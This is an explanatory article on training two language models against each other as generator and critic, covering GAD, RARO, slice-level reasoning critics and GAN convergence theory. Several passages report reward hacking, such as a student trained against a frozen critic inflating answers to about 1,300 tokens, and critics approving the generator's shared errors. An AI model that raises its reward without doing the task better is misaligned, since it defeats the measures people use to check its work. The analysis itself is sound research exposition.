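# Training Two Language Models Against Each Other: Generators, Critics and the Risk of Co-adaptation

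## What does it mean to train two language models against each other?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. After a first round of training on large amounts of text, developers usually have the model's answers scored and use an algorithm to change the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scorer can be a person, a program that checks the result, or a second language model. If developers also train the second model during the same run, each model learns from another model that is changing too.

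The generator is the model that produces answers. Some papers call it the policy, student, actor or prover. The critic is a model that scores, classifies or argues against those answers. A model is frozen if its weights stay fixed during training, and trainable if training updates them.

In a made-up example of one training step, the prompt asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue, suitable for a ten-year-old, and the developers have a reference answer written by a person. The generator samples four answers. The critic gives them 8, 6, 4 and 2 points, and gives the reference 7. One update changes the generator's weights so that the 8-point answer becomes more likely and the 2-point answer less likely. Another update changes the critic's weights so that the reference scores higher relative to all four answers. At the next step, the critic therefore gives fewer points to the kind of answer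 that the generator has just become more likely to produce.

A critic trained to tell the generator's answers from reference answers written by humans or by another model is a discriminator. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a critic in almost exactly this way in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, with eight answers per prompt and a stronger model's answers as the reference. Their critic minimises −log σ(D(reference) − D(answer)), where D is the score and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. For each pair, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has size 1 − σ(difference). In the example, this is 0.73 for the 8-point answer, 0.27 for the 6-point answer and under 0.01 for the 2-point answer, so nearly all of the critic's correction comes from answers that scored close to the reference or above it.

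Two trainable models, or two trainable roles of one model, form an adversarial pair when one tends to gain reward as the other loses it.

The word "critic" has an older meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. There it means a value function, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026), for example, the critic learns to predict, from intermediate states, the reward that a separate checking program will give. A value function helps the system learn, but unlike a critic in the sense used here, it does not help determine what counts as a good answer.

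### How a score changes the weights

Reinforcement learning treats the generator as a policy, a rule for choosing actions, where each action is the next token. Policy-gradient methods sample an answer y to a prompt x, obtain its reward r(y), and move the weights along

r(y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the generator gives that answer, and the gradient ∇ log π is the direction in which the weights must move to make the answer more likely. A high reward produces a large move. If all rewards are positive, though, every sampled answer gets a push upward, the bad ones included, and learning becomes noisy. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect, and call the remainder the advantage.

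Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its baseline from the other answers to the same prompt:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

For the rewards 8, 6, 4 and 2, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is √5, about 2.24. The advantages are then +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage. GRPO also clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, which limits how much one batch can change the generator. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), learns a value function for its baseline. GRPO saves memory by doing without this extra model (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025), but in paired training a trainable critic is likely to use the memory saved.

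The advantages would be the same if the critic had given 108, 106, 104 and 102 points, or even 5.03, 5.01, 4.99 and 4.97. This matters once the critic is learning too, because a critic that can hardly tell four answers apart influences the generator as strongly as one that gives them widely different scores. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) train a generator and a critic together and leave the normalisation of advantages out of their version of GRPO.

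The generator also needs a constraint on how far it changes during training. A KL penalty provides one by lowering the training objective as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the generator as it was before reinforcement learning. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π / π_ref) over the model's own outputs, which is zero when the two distributions agree. An answer that the reference model gives 5% of the time and the trained model gives 20% of the time contributes log 4, about 1.39, whenever it appears. A coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty, which is 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in the work of Chi and colleagues. The critic can also have a KL penalty, as in *EvoRubrics* (2026), where the second model writes rubrics (lists of marking criteria) for the generator's answers.

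### Who rewards the critic

The generator's reward comes from the critic, or from a judge that has seen the critic's output. The critic also needs a source of reward, and the choice of source probably affects what the two models learn more than any other design choice.

| Source of the critic's reward | The critic gains when | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | it ranks the reference above the generator's answer | Chi and colleagues; Cai and colleagues |
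| Ground truth or an outside validator | its scores match checked results, or its advice leads to a better answer | *DeepSeekMath*; *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics* |
| A judge who splits a fixed reward | the judge decides against the generator | Kenton and colleagues |

Reference answers are easy to get where people have already written good ones. But a critic trained to tell them from the generator's answers is rewarded for spotting any difference, whether a factual error or a stylistic habit. Cai and colleagues show their critic the expert's and generator's answers side by side and let it declare a tie, which earns both the critic and the generator a partial reward. Without that option, the critic could only guess when the generator was as good as the expert.

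It is safer to train the scoring model on ground truth, as in *DeepSeekMath*, where it learns from answers that a rule has marked right or wrong. An outside validator can also measure the effect of a critique. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), the critic writes several critiques of one answer, the generator revises the answer under each, and a separate score of the revision becomes the critic's reward. The critic's reward is highest when the generator improves, so the pair is not adversarial. The objection to using ground truth is that anyone who has it could reward the generator with it directly. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) give this reason for withholding it from training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

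Some setups need no reference answer because a third model, usually frozen, judges between the generator and the critic and so sets both rewards. In one setup, the judge votes eight times on each answer, and if six votes favour the generator, the generator receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. However, either model can increase its reward by exploiting any systematic mistake the judge makes.

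Each of these designs relies on an external anchor, a signal that neither trained model can change, such as a program's output, human demonstrations, a validator or a frozen judge. These anchors vary considerably in strength. The results of a program that checks arithmetic are hard to dispute, while a frozen judge's reliability is limited by its worst blind spot.

The two models can update alternately, with each responding to the other's newest version, or simultaneously, from the same batch of answers. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics* alternates by adapting the critic to the current generator, then training the generator on the adapted critic's critiques. In *EvoRubrics*, a judge model scores every answer against every rubric. The two models being trained then update one after the other from those same scores, so neither is trained against the other's latest version until the next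 step.

The second choice is whether the two roles share weights. Chi and colleagues keep two models, and their critic starts as a copy of the generator with an added part that outputs a score. Cai and colleagues, like Kenton and colleagues, train one model to play both roles under different prompts, and put both kinds of example into one batch. *EvoRubrics* shares the main weights but gives each role its own adapter (a small set of added weights). Cai and colleagues say they share weights to reduce memory use and improve generalisation. The drawback is that every update for one role also changes the other, and an error in the shared weights affects both.

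Most language models have been trained under a simpler arrangement, in which developers train a reward model once and then freeze it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the work that produced InstructGPT, a reward model scores the generator's answers, PPO trains the generator to raise those scores, and a KL penalty on each token guards against over-optimising them. If the frozen reward model overrates some poor answers, it will keep overrating them, but a score of 8 means the same thing on the last day of training as on the first. *DeepSeekMath* loosens this scheme a little by retraining the reward model between rounds on the generator's new answers, mixed with 10% of older data.

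Training the critic throughout may remove the false summit, but the score then no longer has a fixed meaning. A generator that wins half its contests at step 100 and half at step 1,000 may have improved greatly alongside its critic, or may not have improved at all. In co-adaptation, each model adapts to its particular partner, and the pair's internal score stops tracking real-world quality. One way to detect this is cross-play, which tests a model against partners from other runs or other checkpoints (saved versions from earlier in training). If a generator does well only against its own critic, it has learned how to satisfy that critic rather than how to produce better output.

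### Where the method comes from

The idea predates large language models. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained one network, the generator, to produce images from random noise and another, the discriminator, to estimate the probability that an image came from the real data. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. The discriminator D maximises, and the generator G minimises, E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))], where x is a real example and z is noise. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs p_data / (p_data + p_g), the share of real examples among everything that looks like x. When the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly, this equals ½ everywhere. They proved that training reaches that point if the discriminator becomes optimal at every step and the generator's distribution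 can move freely. The proof does not carry over to real training, which adjusts the networks' weights instead of changing the distribution directly. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) repeats this restriction. In practice, Goodfellow and colleagues alternated k discriminator steps with one generator step, using k = 1, and warned that training the generator too much between discriminator updates could leave it with too little diversity.

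Those networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would change the final score. This works for images because pixels are continuous. The discriminator's gradient can indicate that a pixel should be slightly brighter, and the calculation continues back into the generator. With text, the calculation can't continue in this way because the generator computes smooth probabilities but then samples a token, and there is no word a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". A tiny change in the weights nearly always leaves the sampled token unchanged and occasionally switches it to another, so the derivative is either zero or undefined.

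The average score over all possible answers is still a smooth function of the weights, because the probabilities are. Its gradient is the average of r(y) · ∇ log π(y | x), the policy-gradient rule given above, and computing it requires nothing from the critic except a numerical score. This is why almost every pair of language models trains by reinforcement learning. The critic can therefore be anything that produces a number, including eight votes from a judge. However, the generator receives only a grade for the whole answer, with no indication of which word to change. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* may be an exception. Its generator works through continuous intermediate states and decodes them into text only at the end, so a gradient can pass through those states.

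*SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) brought the policy gradient into adversarial text generation. The generator was first trained on real sequences, and then the two models took turns training. The generator's reward was the discriminator's estimate that a finished sequence was real, and the discriminator retrained on fresh output mixed with real examples. To score an unfinished sequence, the method completed it several times and averaged the results. The generators were recurrent networks that wrote poems, speeches and music. They were much weaker than present models, but the training loop is recognisably the same. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied the idea to behaviour. Its discriminator learned to tell an expert's actions from a learner's, and the discriminator's output served as a penalty for the learner to minimise. On most of the harder simulated-body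 tasks, the learner almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, although plain copying needed fewer demonstrations on one task, Reacher. The method also limited how far each update could move the learner, because noisy gradients could otherwise destabilise it.

Later work has used the second model in other roles, such as an attacker that writes prompts to draw harmful answers out of a defender. All of these pairs can fail in four ways. The models can cycle through the same strategies, each countering the other's last one, without either getting better. The generator can undergo mode collapse, concentrating on a few kinds of output and dropping other valid ones. Either model can engage in reward hacking, which means raising its reward without doing the intended task better. And the two can come to share the same errors, so that the critic approves the generator's mistakes.

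## What does a trainable critic teach the generator?

How easily a pair fails in these ways depends on what the critic's score measures. For a discriminator, theory specifies this exactly. Chi and colleagues at Microsoft Research call their method generative adversarial distillation (GAD). Distillation trains a student model to imitate a stronger teacher model. In GAD, the student is the generator, and the reference answers come from a commercial teacher whose developer does not release its probabilities. The critic's loss, given earlier as −log σ(D(reference) − D(answer)), comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which one item beats another with probability σ(difference between their scores). Minimising this loss produces the scores that best predict which of two answers came from the teacher. The generator's reward is D(answer), the score of its own answer.

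### What the best possible score measures

For a single prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the teacher gives answer y, and π(y) the probability that the generator does. Assume that there are finitely many possible answers and that both models give each of them some probability. For any two answers A and B, let d be D(A) − D(B). The critic can meet this pair in two ways:

- The teacher gave A and the generator gave B. This happens with probability p(A)π(B), and the loss is −log σ(d).
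- The teacher gave B and the generator gave A. This happens with probability p(B)π(A), and the loss is −log σ(−d).

The expected loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to d is zero:

p(A)π(B) · σ(−d) = p(B)π(A) · σ(d)

Since σ(d)/σ(−d) = eᵈ, it follows that

d = log [p(A)/π(A)] − log [p(B)/π(B)]

One score meets this condition for every pair at once:

D(y) = log [p(y)/π(y)] + c

The constant c is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean and has no effect on training. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) prove the result in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* and illustrate it with a prompt that has only two kinds of answer, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the generator does the reverse. The best score is log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, for A and log(0.2/0.8), about −1.39, for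 B. The gap between them is log 16, or about 2.77.

The gap changes as the generator does. When the generator gives A half the time, the gap is log 4, or about 1.39. At 80% it is zero. If the generator overshoots to 90%, the gap becomes −0.81 and the critic scores B higher. A critic that stays accurate as the generator changes pushes it towards the teacher's proportions from either side. More generally, the average of log(p/π) over the generator's own answers is the negative of the KL divergence from generator to teacher. With a perfectly trained critic, each small policy-gradient step moves the generator in the direction that reduces this divergence.

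The formula compares how often the teacher and the generator give an answer, regardless of whether the answer is good. If the teacher makes a certain mistake in 30% of its answers and the generator makes it in 10%, the mistake scores log 3, about 1.10, and the generator learns to make it more often. A correct answer that the generator gives twice as often as the teacher scores log ½, about −0.69. The critic therefore trains the generator to resemble the reference answers, which is useful only to the extent that those answers are good.

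When the generator's distribution matches the teacher's, every ratio is 1 and every answer gets the same score. The critic then gives each answer in a pair a probability of ½ of being the teacher's. Its loss is log 2, about 0.69, and further training can't lower it. But a critic trained on samples would still give slightly different scores to different answers. GRPO would turn this noise into advantages of the usual size, so the generator would keep changing even after it matched the teacher.

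Actual runs seem to stay well short of this point. Ma and colleagues ran GAD themselves and tested the critic on fresh pairs before each of 748 updates. It ranked the teacher's answer higher 89.4% of the time on average, and its accuracy fell below 50% in only six tests. If the generator had matched the teacher perfectly, the critic's accuracy would have been around 50% throughout.

### How well GAD works

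The teacher in the main experiments was GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model. Chi and colleagues collected its answers to 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. The students were five open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, three from the Qwen2.5 family and two from the Llama 3 family. Training took about 2,400 steps of 256 prompts. The first third was a warm-up in which the student learned to reproduce the teacher's answers word for word, while the critic learned to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The remaining 1,600 or so steps were adversarial. Training the largest student took about 30 hours on 16 H100 processors.

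The baseline was plain imitation, in which the student only learns to reproduce the teacher's text. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote its own answer to each test prompt and then graded both that answer and the student's from 1 to 10. The reported score is the student's grade as a percentage of the two grades combined, so 50 means the student and GPT-4o received equal grades. If GPT-4o's answers receive an 8, a rise in the score from 48.7 to 50.8 means the student's grade rose from about 7.6 to about 8.3.

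| Student | Before training | Plain imitation | GAD | Mean length of GAD answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 395 |

These scores are from 500 held-out LMSYS prompts, on which the teacher scored 51.7 and its answers averaged 329 tokens. On three other prompt collections, plain imitation helped the Qwen students little and sometimes made them worse, while GAD improved all five students on all three. Human evaluators also compared three of the GAD-trained students with the same models untrained and trained by plain imitation. In almost every comparison, they preferred the GAD version more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time.

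Chi and colleagues describe the 14-billion-weight student as comparable to its teacher, but it was already close before training. It started 1.7 points behind the teacher on LMSYS, less than a point behind on two other test sets and level on the fourth. After GAD it outscored the teacher on all four, which imitation alone can't explain. On LMSYS, the GAD students wrote answers 13% to 33% longer than the teacher's, and also longer than their own before training. If GPT-4o scores longer answers higher, some of the gain came from length.

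The runs by Ma and colleagues help check the main result because they used three other judge models. GAD beat plain imitation on average in all six combinations of student and judge, but the margin varied from 0.1 to 2.4 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.5 under one Qwen judge, 0.1 under a newer Qwen judge and 1.9 under Google's Gemma. Ma and colleagues were testing whether a pool of older answers for the critic would improve GAD, so they had no special reason to make the original version look good. GAD's advantage over imitation seems real but small, and its size depends on the judge.

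### Would a frozen critic have done as well?

In the most important experiment for paired training, Chi and colleagues tested a critic that did not train alongside the student. They trained the student for one epoch (one pass through the data) by plain imitation, froze it, and trained a critic for two epochs to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. Then they froze the critic and trained the student on its scores. After about 300 steps, the student was hacking the reward. Its answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens, about four times the teacher's average, and no longer resembled the teacher's. The co-trained pair showed no sign of this. Chi and colleagues describe the pair as stable over thousands of steps, although only about 1,600 of the 2,400 steps were adversarial.

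The density ratio suggests why. In the two-answer example, a critic frozen at the start continues to score A 2.77 points above B however often the generator gives A, so the generator can keep raising its average reward until it gives only A, far past the teacher's 80%. A KL penalty with β = 1 would stop it at exactly 80% if the reward were not rescaled, because the best policy is then the starting distribution multiplied by e to the power of the score: 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for A and 0.8 × ¼ = 0.2 for B. GAD's coefficient of 0.001 allows almost any change. With real text, a second problem is that a frozen critic has only learned to score the kinds of answer that the old student produced. It was trained on few or no answers of 1,300 tokens, so its scores for them are extrapolations. A trainable critic would receive such answers in its next batch, marked as the student's, and would lower their scores.

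The comparison covers only one kind of frozen critic, though. A critic trained only to separate one student from one teacher may fail sooner than a reward model trained on human judgements of many models' answers. Chi and colleagues also compare only the two extremes, and retraining the critic every few hundred steps might have been enough.

Their method of choosing checkpoints raises another doubt. They saved the student every 50 steps and, for each experiment, reported the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those with acceptable answer lengths. This selection affects the scores and the hacking claim differently.

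Checkpoint selection may have inflated the scores. The adversarial phase produced about 32 checkpoints. If their scores varied independently around the same true level with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best score would be about 0.6 points too high on average. GAD's lead over plain imitation on LMSYS was 0.5 and 0.6 points for the two Llama students. Chi and colleagues chose the baselines' checkpoints by the same rule, so part of the bias cancels out, but scores probably fluctuate more between checkpoints in reinforcement learning than in imitation. The Qwen students' leads of 1.4 to 1.6 points are harder to explain this way.

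The claim about hacking is better supported because it rests on whole runs, and choosing a checkpoint afterwards cannot hide a jump to 1,300 tokens at step 300. However, the use of a length limit when choosing checkpoints suggests that some exceeded it, and the finished GAD students wrote longer answers than their teacher. Length was also the visible symptom in the frozen run. A co-trained student could have raised its critic's score in some other way, such as with a confident tone or heavy formatting, and a length curve would not have revealed it. The experiment is good evidence that training the critic prevents crude, runaway reward hacking for 1,600 steps, but weak evidence that it prevents milder forms, and it provides little evidence about longer runs.

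### A critic that compares answers and can call a tie

GAD's critic outputs a number without giving reasons, whereas Cai and colleagues use a critic that writes out its reasoning before reaching a verdict. Their method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO, ICML 2026), is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, a way of finding a reward that would make an expert's behaviour the best choice. They derive a rule much like GAD's, which raises the reward on expert answers and lowers it on the generator's.

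In the simplest version, the critic reads one answer and labels it as the expert's or the generator's. The critic gets a reward of 1 for a correct label, and the generator gets 1 whenever the critic labels its answer as the expert's. This works badly when the generator nearly matches the expert. The critic has no other answer to compare with, and if the generator matches the expert exactly, the critic can only guess. The generator's reward is then 0 or 1 with equal probability, which gives it a standard deviation of 0.5 and no information about the answer. Cai and colleagues observed highly variable rewards when they trained this version.

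RARO's side-by-side comparison, in which the critic does not know which answer is which, uses these rewards instead:

critic's reward = 1 if it picks the expert's answer, τ_crit if it declares a tie, 0 otherwise

generator's reward = 1 if the critic picks the generator's answer, τ_pol if it declares a tie, 0 otherwise

On the two mathematical tasks, declaring a tie gave the critic a reward of τ_crit = 0.55 and the generator a reward of τ_pol = 0.6. The critic's expected reward for choosing an answer equals its probability of being right, so it should choose when it is 90% sure which answer is the expert's and declare a tie when it is only 52% sure. If the generator's answers match the expert's perfectly, the critic should always declare a tie, and the generator earns 0.6 for every answer. All the answers to a prompt then have the same reward and an advantage of zero, so the generator stops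 changing. The pair can therefore settle at this point, which they could not do if the critic were forced to guess. The two rewards for a tie add up to 1.15, while those for a decision add up to 1, so the game is not quite zero-sum.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks using Qwen2.5 models. In Countdown, the generator must combine four given numbers to make 24, so an answer takes seconds to check but much longer to find. DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems, many of which are as hard to check as to solve. A program can verify the final answer on both of these tasks, so RARO, which learned only from the expert answers, can be compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on verified answers.

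| Task and model size | Before training (% correct) | Best other method without a verifier | RARO | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

On Countdown, RARO achieved 94% of the improvement that the verifier made possible. On DeepMath it achieved between 55% and 60% at all three model sizes. This gap fits a difference in what the critic can recognise on each task, which limits what the generator can learn. A critic can check a Countdown answer by doing the arithmetic, but to choose between two different answers to a DeepMath problem it often has to solve the problem itself, with the same weights as the generator it is judging.

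The frequency of ties supports the same conclusion. After about 150 steps of RARO's training, the critic settled into declaring a tie in around 70% of its verdicts. If that figure comes from the smallest DeepMath model, which answered only 41% of test problems correctly even after training, then at least 29% of comparisons were probably ties between a right answer and a wrong one. Although the critic let many errors pass, its remaining verdicts were enough to improve the generator. The critic also learned something about correctness that was useful after training. When Cai and colleagues had the 7-billion-weight generator write 16 answers to each problem and the critic pick a winner through a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%.

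The third task was poetry, for which no verifier exists. The expert answers were about 40,000 published poems, and GPT-5 wrote a short prompt for each. GPT-5 also judged the results on 256 held-out prompts. It chose the poem from the largest RARO model over the human one 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% for a model trained by plain imitation and 1.2% for the untrained model. RARO's average score was 77 out of 100, about 11 points above the best alternative. These figures are harder to interpret than the mathematical ones because GPT-5's judgments are the only measure of success. The judge was not part of the training loop, though, so the generator could not adapt to it directly.

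Training was also least steady on poetry. The generator's and critic's rewards both oscillated, as did the validation score as it rose, whereas rewards on the mathematical tasks were stable. The critic's reward for declaring a tie was only 0.5 on poetry, so when the poems were evenly matched it would have earned as much on average by guessing. That may have contributed to the instability, as may the lack of a single right answer on which the critic's verdicts could settle.

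A RARO training step took 15% longer than a step of ordinary reinforcement learning with a verifier on Countdown, and 32% longer on DeepMath. RARO also needed more steps to reach a given accuracy, since the critic first has to learn to tell the answers apart. It is therefore most useful for tasks like poetry, which have plenty of good examples but no way to check an answer automatically.

### Judging a chain of reasoning in slices

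Both methods give one reward for a whole answer. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, use the critic to find out where an argument goes wrong. Their generator writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer. A simple rule cuts the chain at line breaks and similar markers into slices of roughly 320 tokens, and the critic says yes or no to whether each slice is sound. The generator's reward is

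(1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) + (share of slices judged sound)

A chain of ten slices with eight judged sound and a wrong final answer gets a reward of 0.8, while one with five judged sound and a correct answer gets 1.5. Under these equal weights, no chain with a wrong answer can get a higher reward than a chain with a correct one, so the critic's judgments mostly rank chains that have the same outcome. This ranking is useful on hard problems, where every sampled answer may be wrong and the answer check alone gives the generator nothing to learn from.

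The critic's reward also has two parts. The first is the discriminator objective from *Generative Adversarial Nets*, which here rewards the critic for telling the generator's slices from slices of a stronger model's reasoning. The second, with half the weight, rewards it for approving slices of chains that end in a correct answer and rejecting slices of chains that don't. Before joint training, Liu and colleagues trained the critic on yes-or-no judgements from OpenAI's o4-mini.

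The known answers to the problems are thus the external check on both models, since they are used in the generator's reward and the critic's. However, they only loosely reward the critic for recognising sound reasoning. If a chain has nine sound slices and one with an arithmetic slip that makes the final answer wrong, a critic that judges all ten slices correctly agrees with the outcome on only one of them. It gets 0.1 for agreement, while a critic that rejects the whole chain gets 1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this signal is noisy. The discriminator part of the critic's reward does not directly reward soundness either, since it favours rejecting anything the generator wrote. The critic learns which steps to treat as sound from the combination of these rewards and from its initial training.

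*Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, reports large gains on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. A 7-billion-weight generator rose from 54.0% to 61.3% on the 2024 problems, and an 8-billion-weight one from 43.7% to 53.7%. The gains were smaller where the models were already strong, such as half a point on a benchmark where the first generator started at 94.3%. Liu and colleagues broke down the 7-billion-weight generator's improvement by adding the parts one at a time:

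| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Answer check only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| Answer check and frozen slice critic | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| Same, critic trained on agreement with the answer | 59.4 | 42.8 |
| Same, critic trained to spot the generator's slices | 60.2 | 43.3 |
| Same, critic trained on both | 61.3 | 44.3 |

Of the 7.3 points gained on the 2024 problems, 2.3 came from the answer check, another 2.3 from adding a frozen critic and 2.7 from training that critic alongside the generator. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so 2.7 points is less than one problem. Liu and colleagues averaged over three training runs with ten samples each, which reduces the noise from sampling but not the risk that the 30 problems are unrepresentative. The methods ranked in the same order on the 2025 problems, which makes the result more credible.

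Training with a frozen critic did not fail here as it did in GAD. Joint training lasted only 400 steps, not much longer than the 300 after which GAD's frozen run went wrong, so a longer run might have failed too. But the answer check probably prevented the failure. A generator that pads its reasoning to raise a frozen critic's score can gain at most one point, and it loses a full point if the padding leads to a wrong answer. When the reward includes such a check, training the critic is a moderate improvement over freezing it. In GAD, the critic's score was the entire reward apart from a very weak KL penalty, and training worked only when the critic was trained too.

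Liu and colleagues also removed the answer check from the generator's reward, stopping each chain after three slices and rewarding the generator only for the critic's verdicts. The generator reached 57.7% on AIME 2024 after 6 hours of training, compared with 56.3% after 16 hours with the answer check alone. A chain that stops after three slices has no final answer for the critic to agree with. Any information about correctness in the critic's verdicts in this setting presumably came from o4-mini's judgements and the stronger model's reasoning.

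In a last experiment, they trained the critic on a purely stylistic task, telling the reasoning of Google's Gemini from that of DeepSeek-R1, and then trained the generator and critic together. Ten students acting as expert judges compared excerpts of the generator's reasoning with excerpts of Gemini's. Before the joint training, the judges could tell which was which 82.3% of the time, and afterwards 55.9%, close to chance. The generator never saw Gemini's reasoning during its training, so it learned the style entirely from the critic's verdicts, as expected from the density ratio.

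## Why do two models that learn at once fail to settle?

Joint training improved the generator in each of these experiments, but the two models did not necessarily settle. A pair has settled when it reaches an equilibrium, a state in which neither model could gain by changing on its own. A single model that trains against a fixed score can get close to such a state by making small changes that raise the score. When the critic is training too, a change that raises the generator's score against the current critic may lower it against the next one.

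The smallest game with this problem has one number for each player. One player controls x and tries to make the product xy as small as possible. The other controls y and tries to make it as large as possible. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Gradient training moves each number in proportion to the slope of xy with respect to that number, which is y for the first player and x for the second. With a step size of h, one simultaneous update is

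x → x − h·y

y → y + h·x

The squared distance from the equilibrium is now (x − hy)² + (y + hx)². The cross terms cancel, which leaves (1 + h²)(x² + y²), so every step multiplies the distance by √(1 + h²). For h = 0.1 this factor is √1.01, or about 1.005, and 100 steps multiply the distance by 1.64. The pair spirals outwards, and each lap around the equilibrium takes about 63 steps and increases the distance by 37%. A step size of 0.01 cuts the growth to about 3% per lap but doesn't stop it.

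If the players alternate, the second player responds to the new x instead of the old one. The quantity x² + y² − h·xy then stays exactly constant, so the pair follows a slightly flattened circle. Its distance from the equilibrium varies by about 5% but never shrinks permanently.

The remedy is to damp one of the players. Suppose we also penalise the second player by (γ/2)·y², where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Its update becomes y → y + h·(x − γy), so each step removes a fraction hγ of y. The spectral radius of the update is the factor by which the distance changes per step in the long run. With γ = 1 and h = 0.1, it is √0.91, or about 0.954, so the pair now spirals inwards. Each version in the table starts at x = 1 and y = 0, with h = 0.1.

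| Update | Long-run factor per step | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, no penalty | 1.005 | 1.64 |
| Alternating, no penalty | 1 | between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Simultaneous, penalty of strength 1 | 0.954 | 0.008 |
| Simultaneous, penalty of strength 2 | 0.900 | 0.0004 |
| Simultaneous, penalty of strength 10 | 0.990 | 0.37 |

A penalty of strength 2 removes the rotation. At strength 10, the second player can hardly move from zero, so it has little effect on the first, and x shrinks slowly.

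### A generator and a critic with one weight each

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) builds nearly the same game from a generator and a critic. In its Dirac-GAN (GAN stands for generative adversarial network), every real example is the number 0, the generator always outputs θ, and the critic gives any number z the score ψ·z, where a high score marks z as generated. Near the equilibrium, this game with the loss from *Generative Adversarial Nets* behaves like the xy game with half the step size.

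For this example, Mescheder and colleagues proved that simultaneous training moves away from the equilibrium at any learning rate. In their runs, alternating training circled it. Even with an infinitely small learning rate, θ² + ψ² stays constant, so the models get no closer to the equilibrium. Extra critic updates between generator updates don't help either.

The cause is easiest to see in the xy game, where x is the generator's error and y is the slope of the critic's score. If the game starts at x = 1 and y = 0, the generator's error is almost zero after 16 steps, but by then the critic's slope has risen to 1.08, close to its maximum. The critic therefore pushes hardest just when the generator is right, and the generator overshoots. Nothing in the game returns the slope to zero once the generator has matched the data. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*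 (2019) likewise explains that the generator oscillates around the match unless the critic's gradient is zero there.

Mescheder and colleagues add the missing force by penalizing the squared slope of the critic's score, either at real examples (R1) or at generated ones (R2). In the Dirac-GAN, both penalties reduce to (γ/2)·ψ², the penalty from the xy game. Adding random noise to the real and generated data also makes training converge there. The Wasserstein GAN, a popular redesign of the loss, still fails to converge if the critic gets a fixed number of updates per generator update.

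They also prove that, for networks of any size, training with either penalty and small enough learning rates converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium. The proof assumes that some setting of the generator's weights reproduces the data exactly, and that the critic can detect any departure from an exact match. It doesn't show whether training gets close to the equilibrium in the first place.

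On images, the results agree with the theory. Without a penalty, training on all 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection and on large photographs of celebrities quickly led to mode collapse, while training with the R1 penalty was stable. On simple two-dimensional problems, though, the penalised versions did only slightly better than the original. Mescheder and colleagues point out that an undamped pair can have other stable equilibria, which the Dirac-GAN is too small to contain. The Dirac-GAN proves that convergence isn't guaranteed, but not that a particular large pair will circle.

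Applying these results to text takes some care. A student with 7 billion weights probably can't reproduce a much larger teacher exactly, so the main assumption of the convergence proof probably fails. The penalty also has no direct equivalent for text, because it measures how the score responds to a slight change in the input, and discrete tokens can't be changed slightly. A text version would have to penalise something else, such as the size of the critic's scores.

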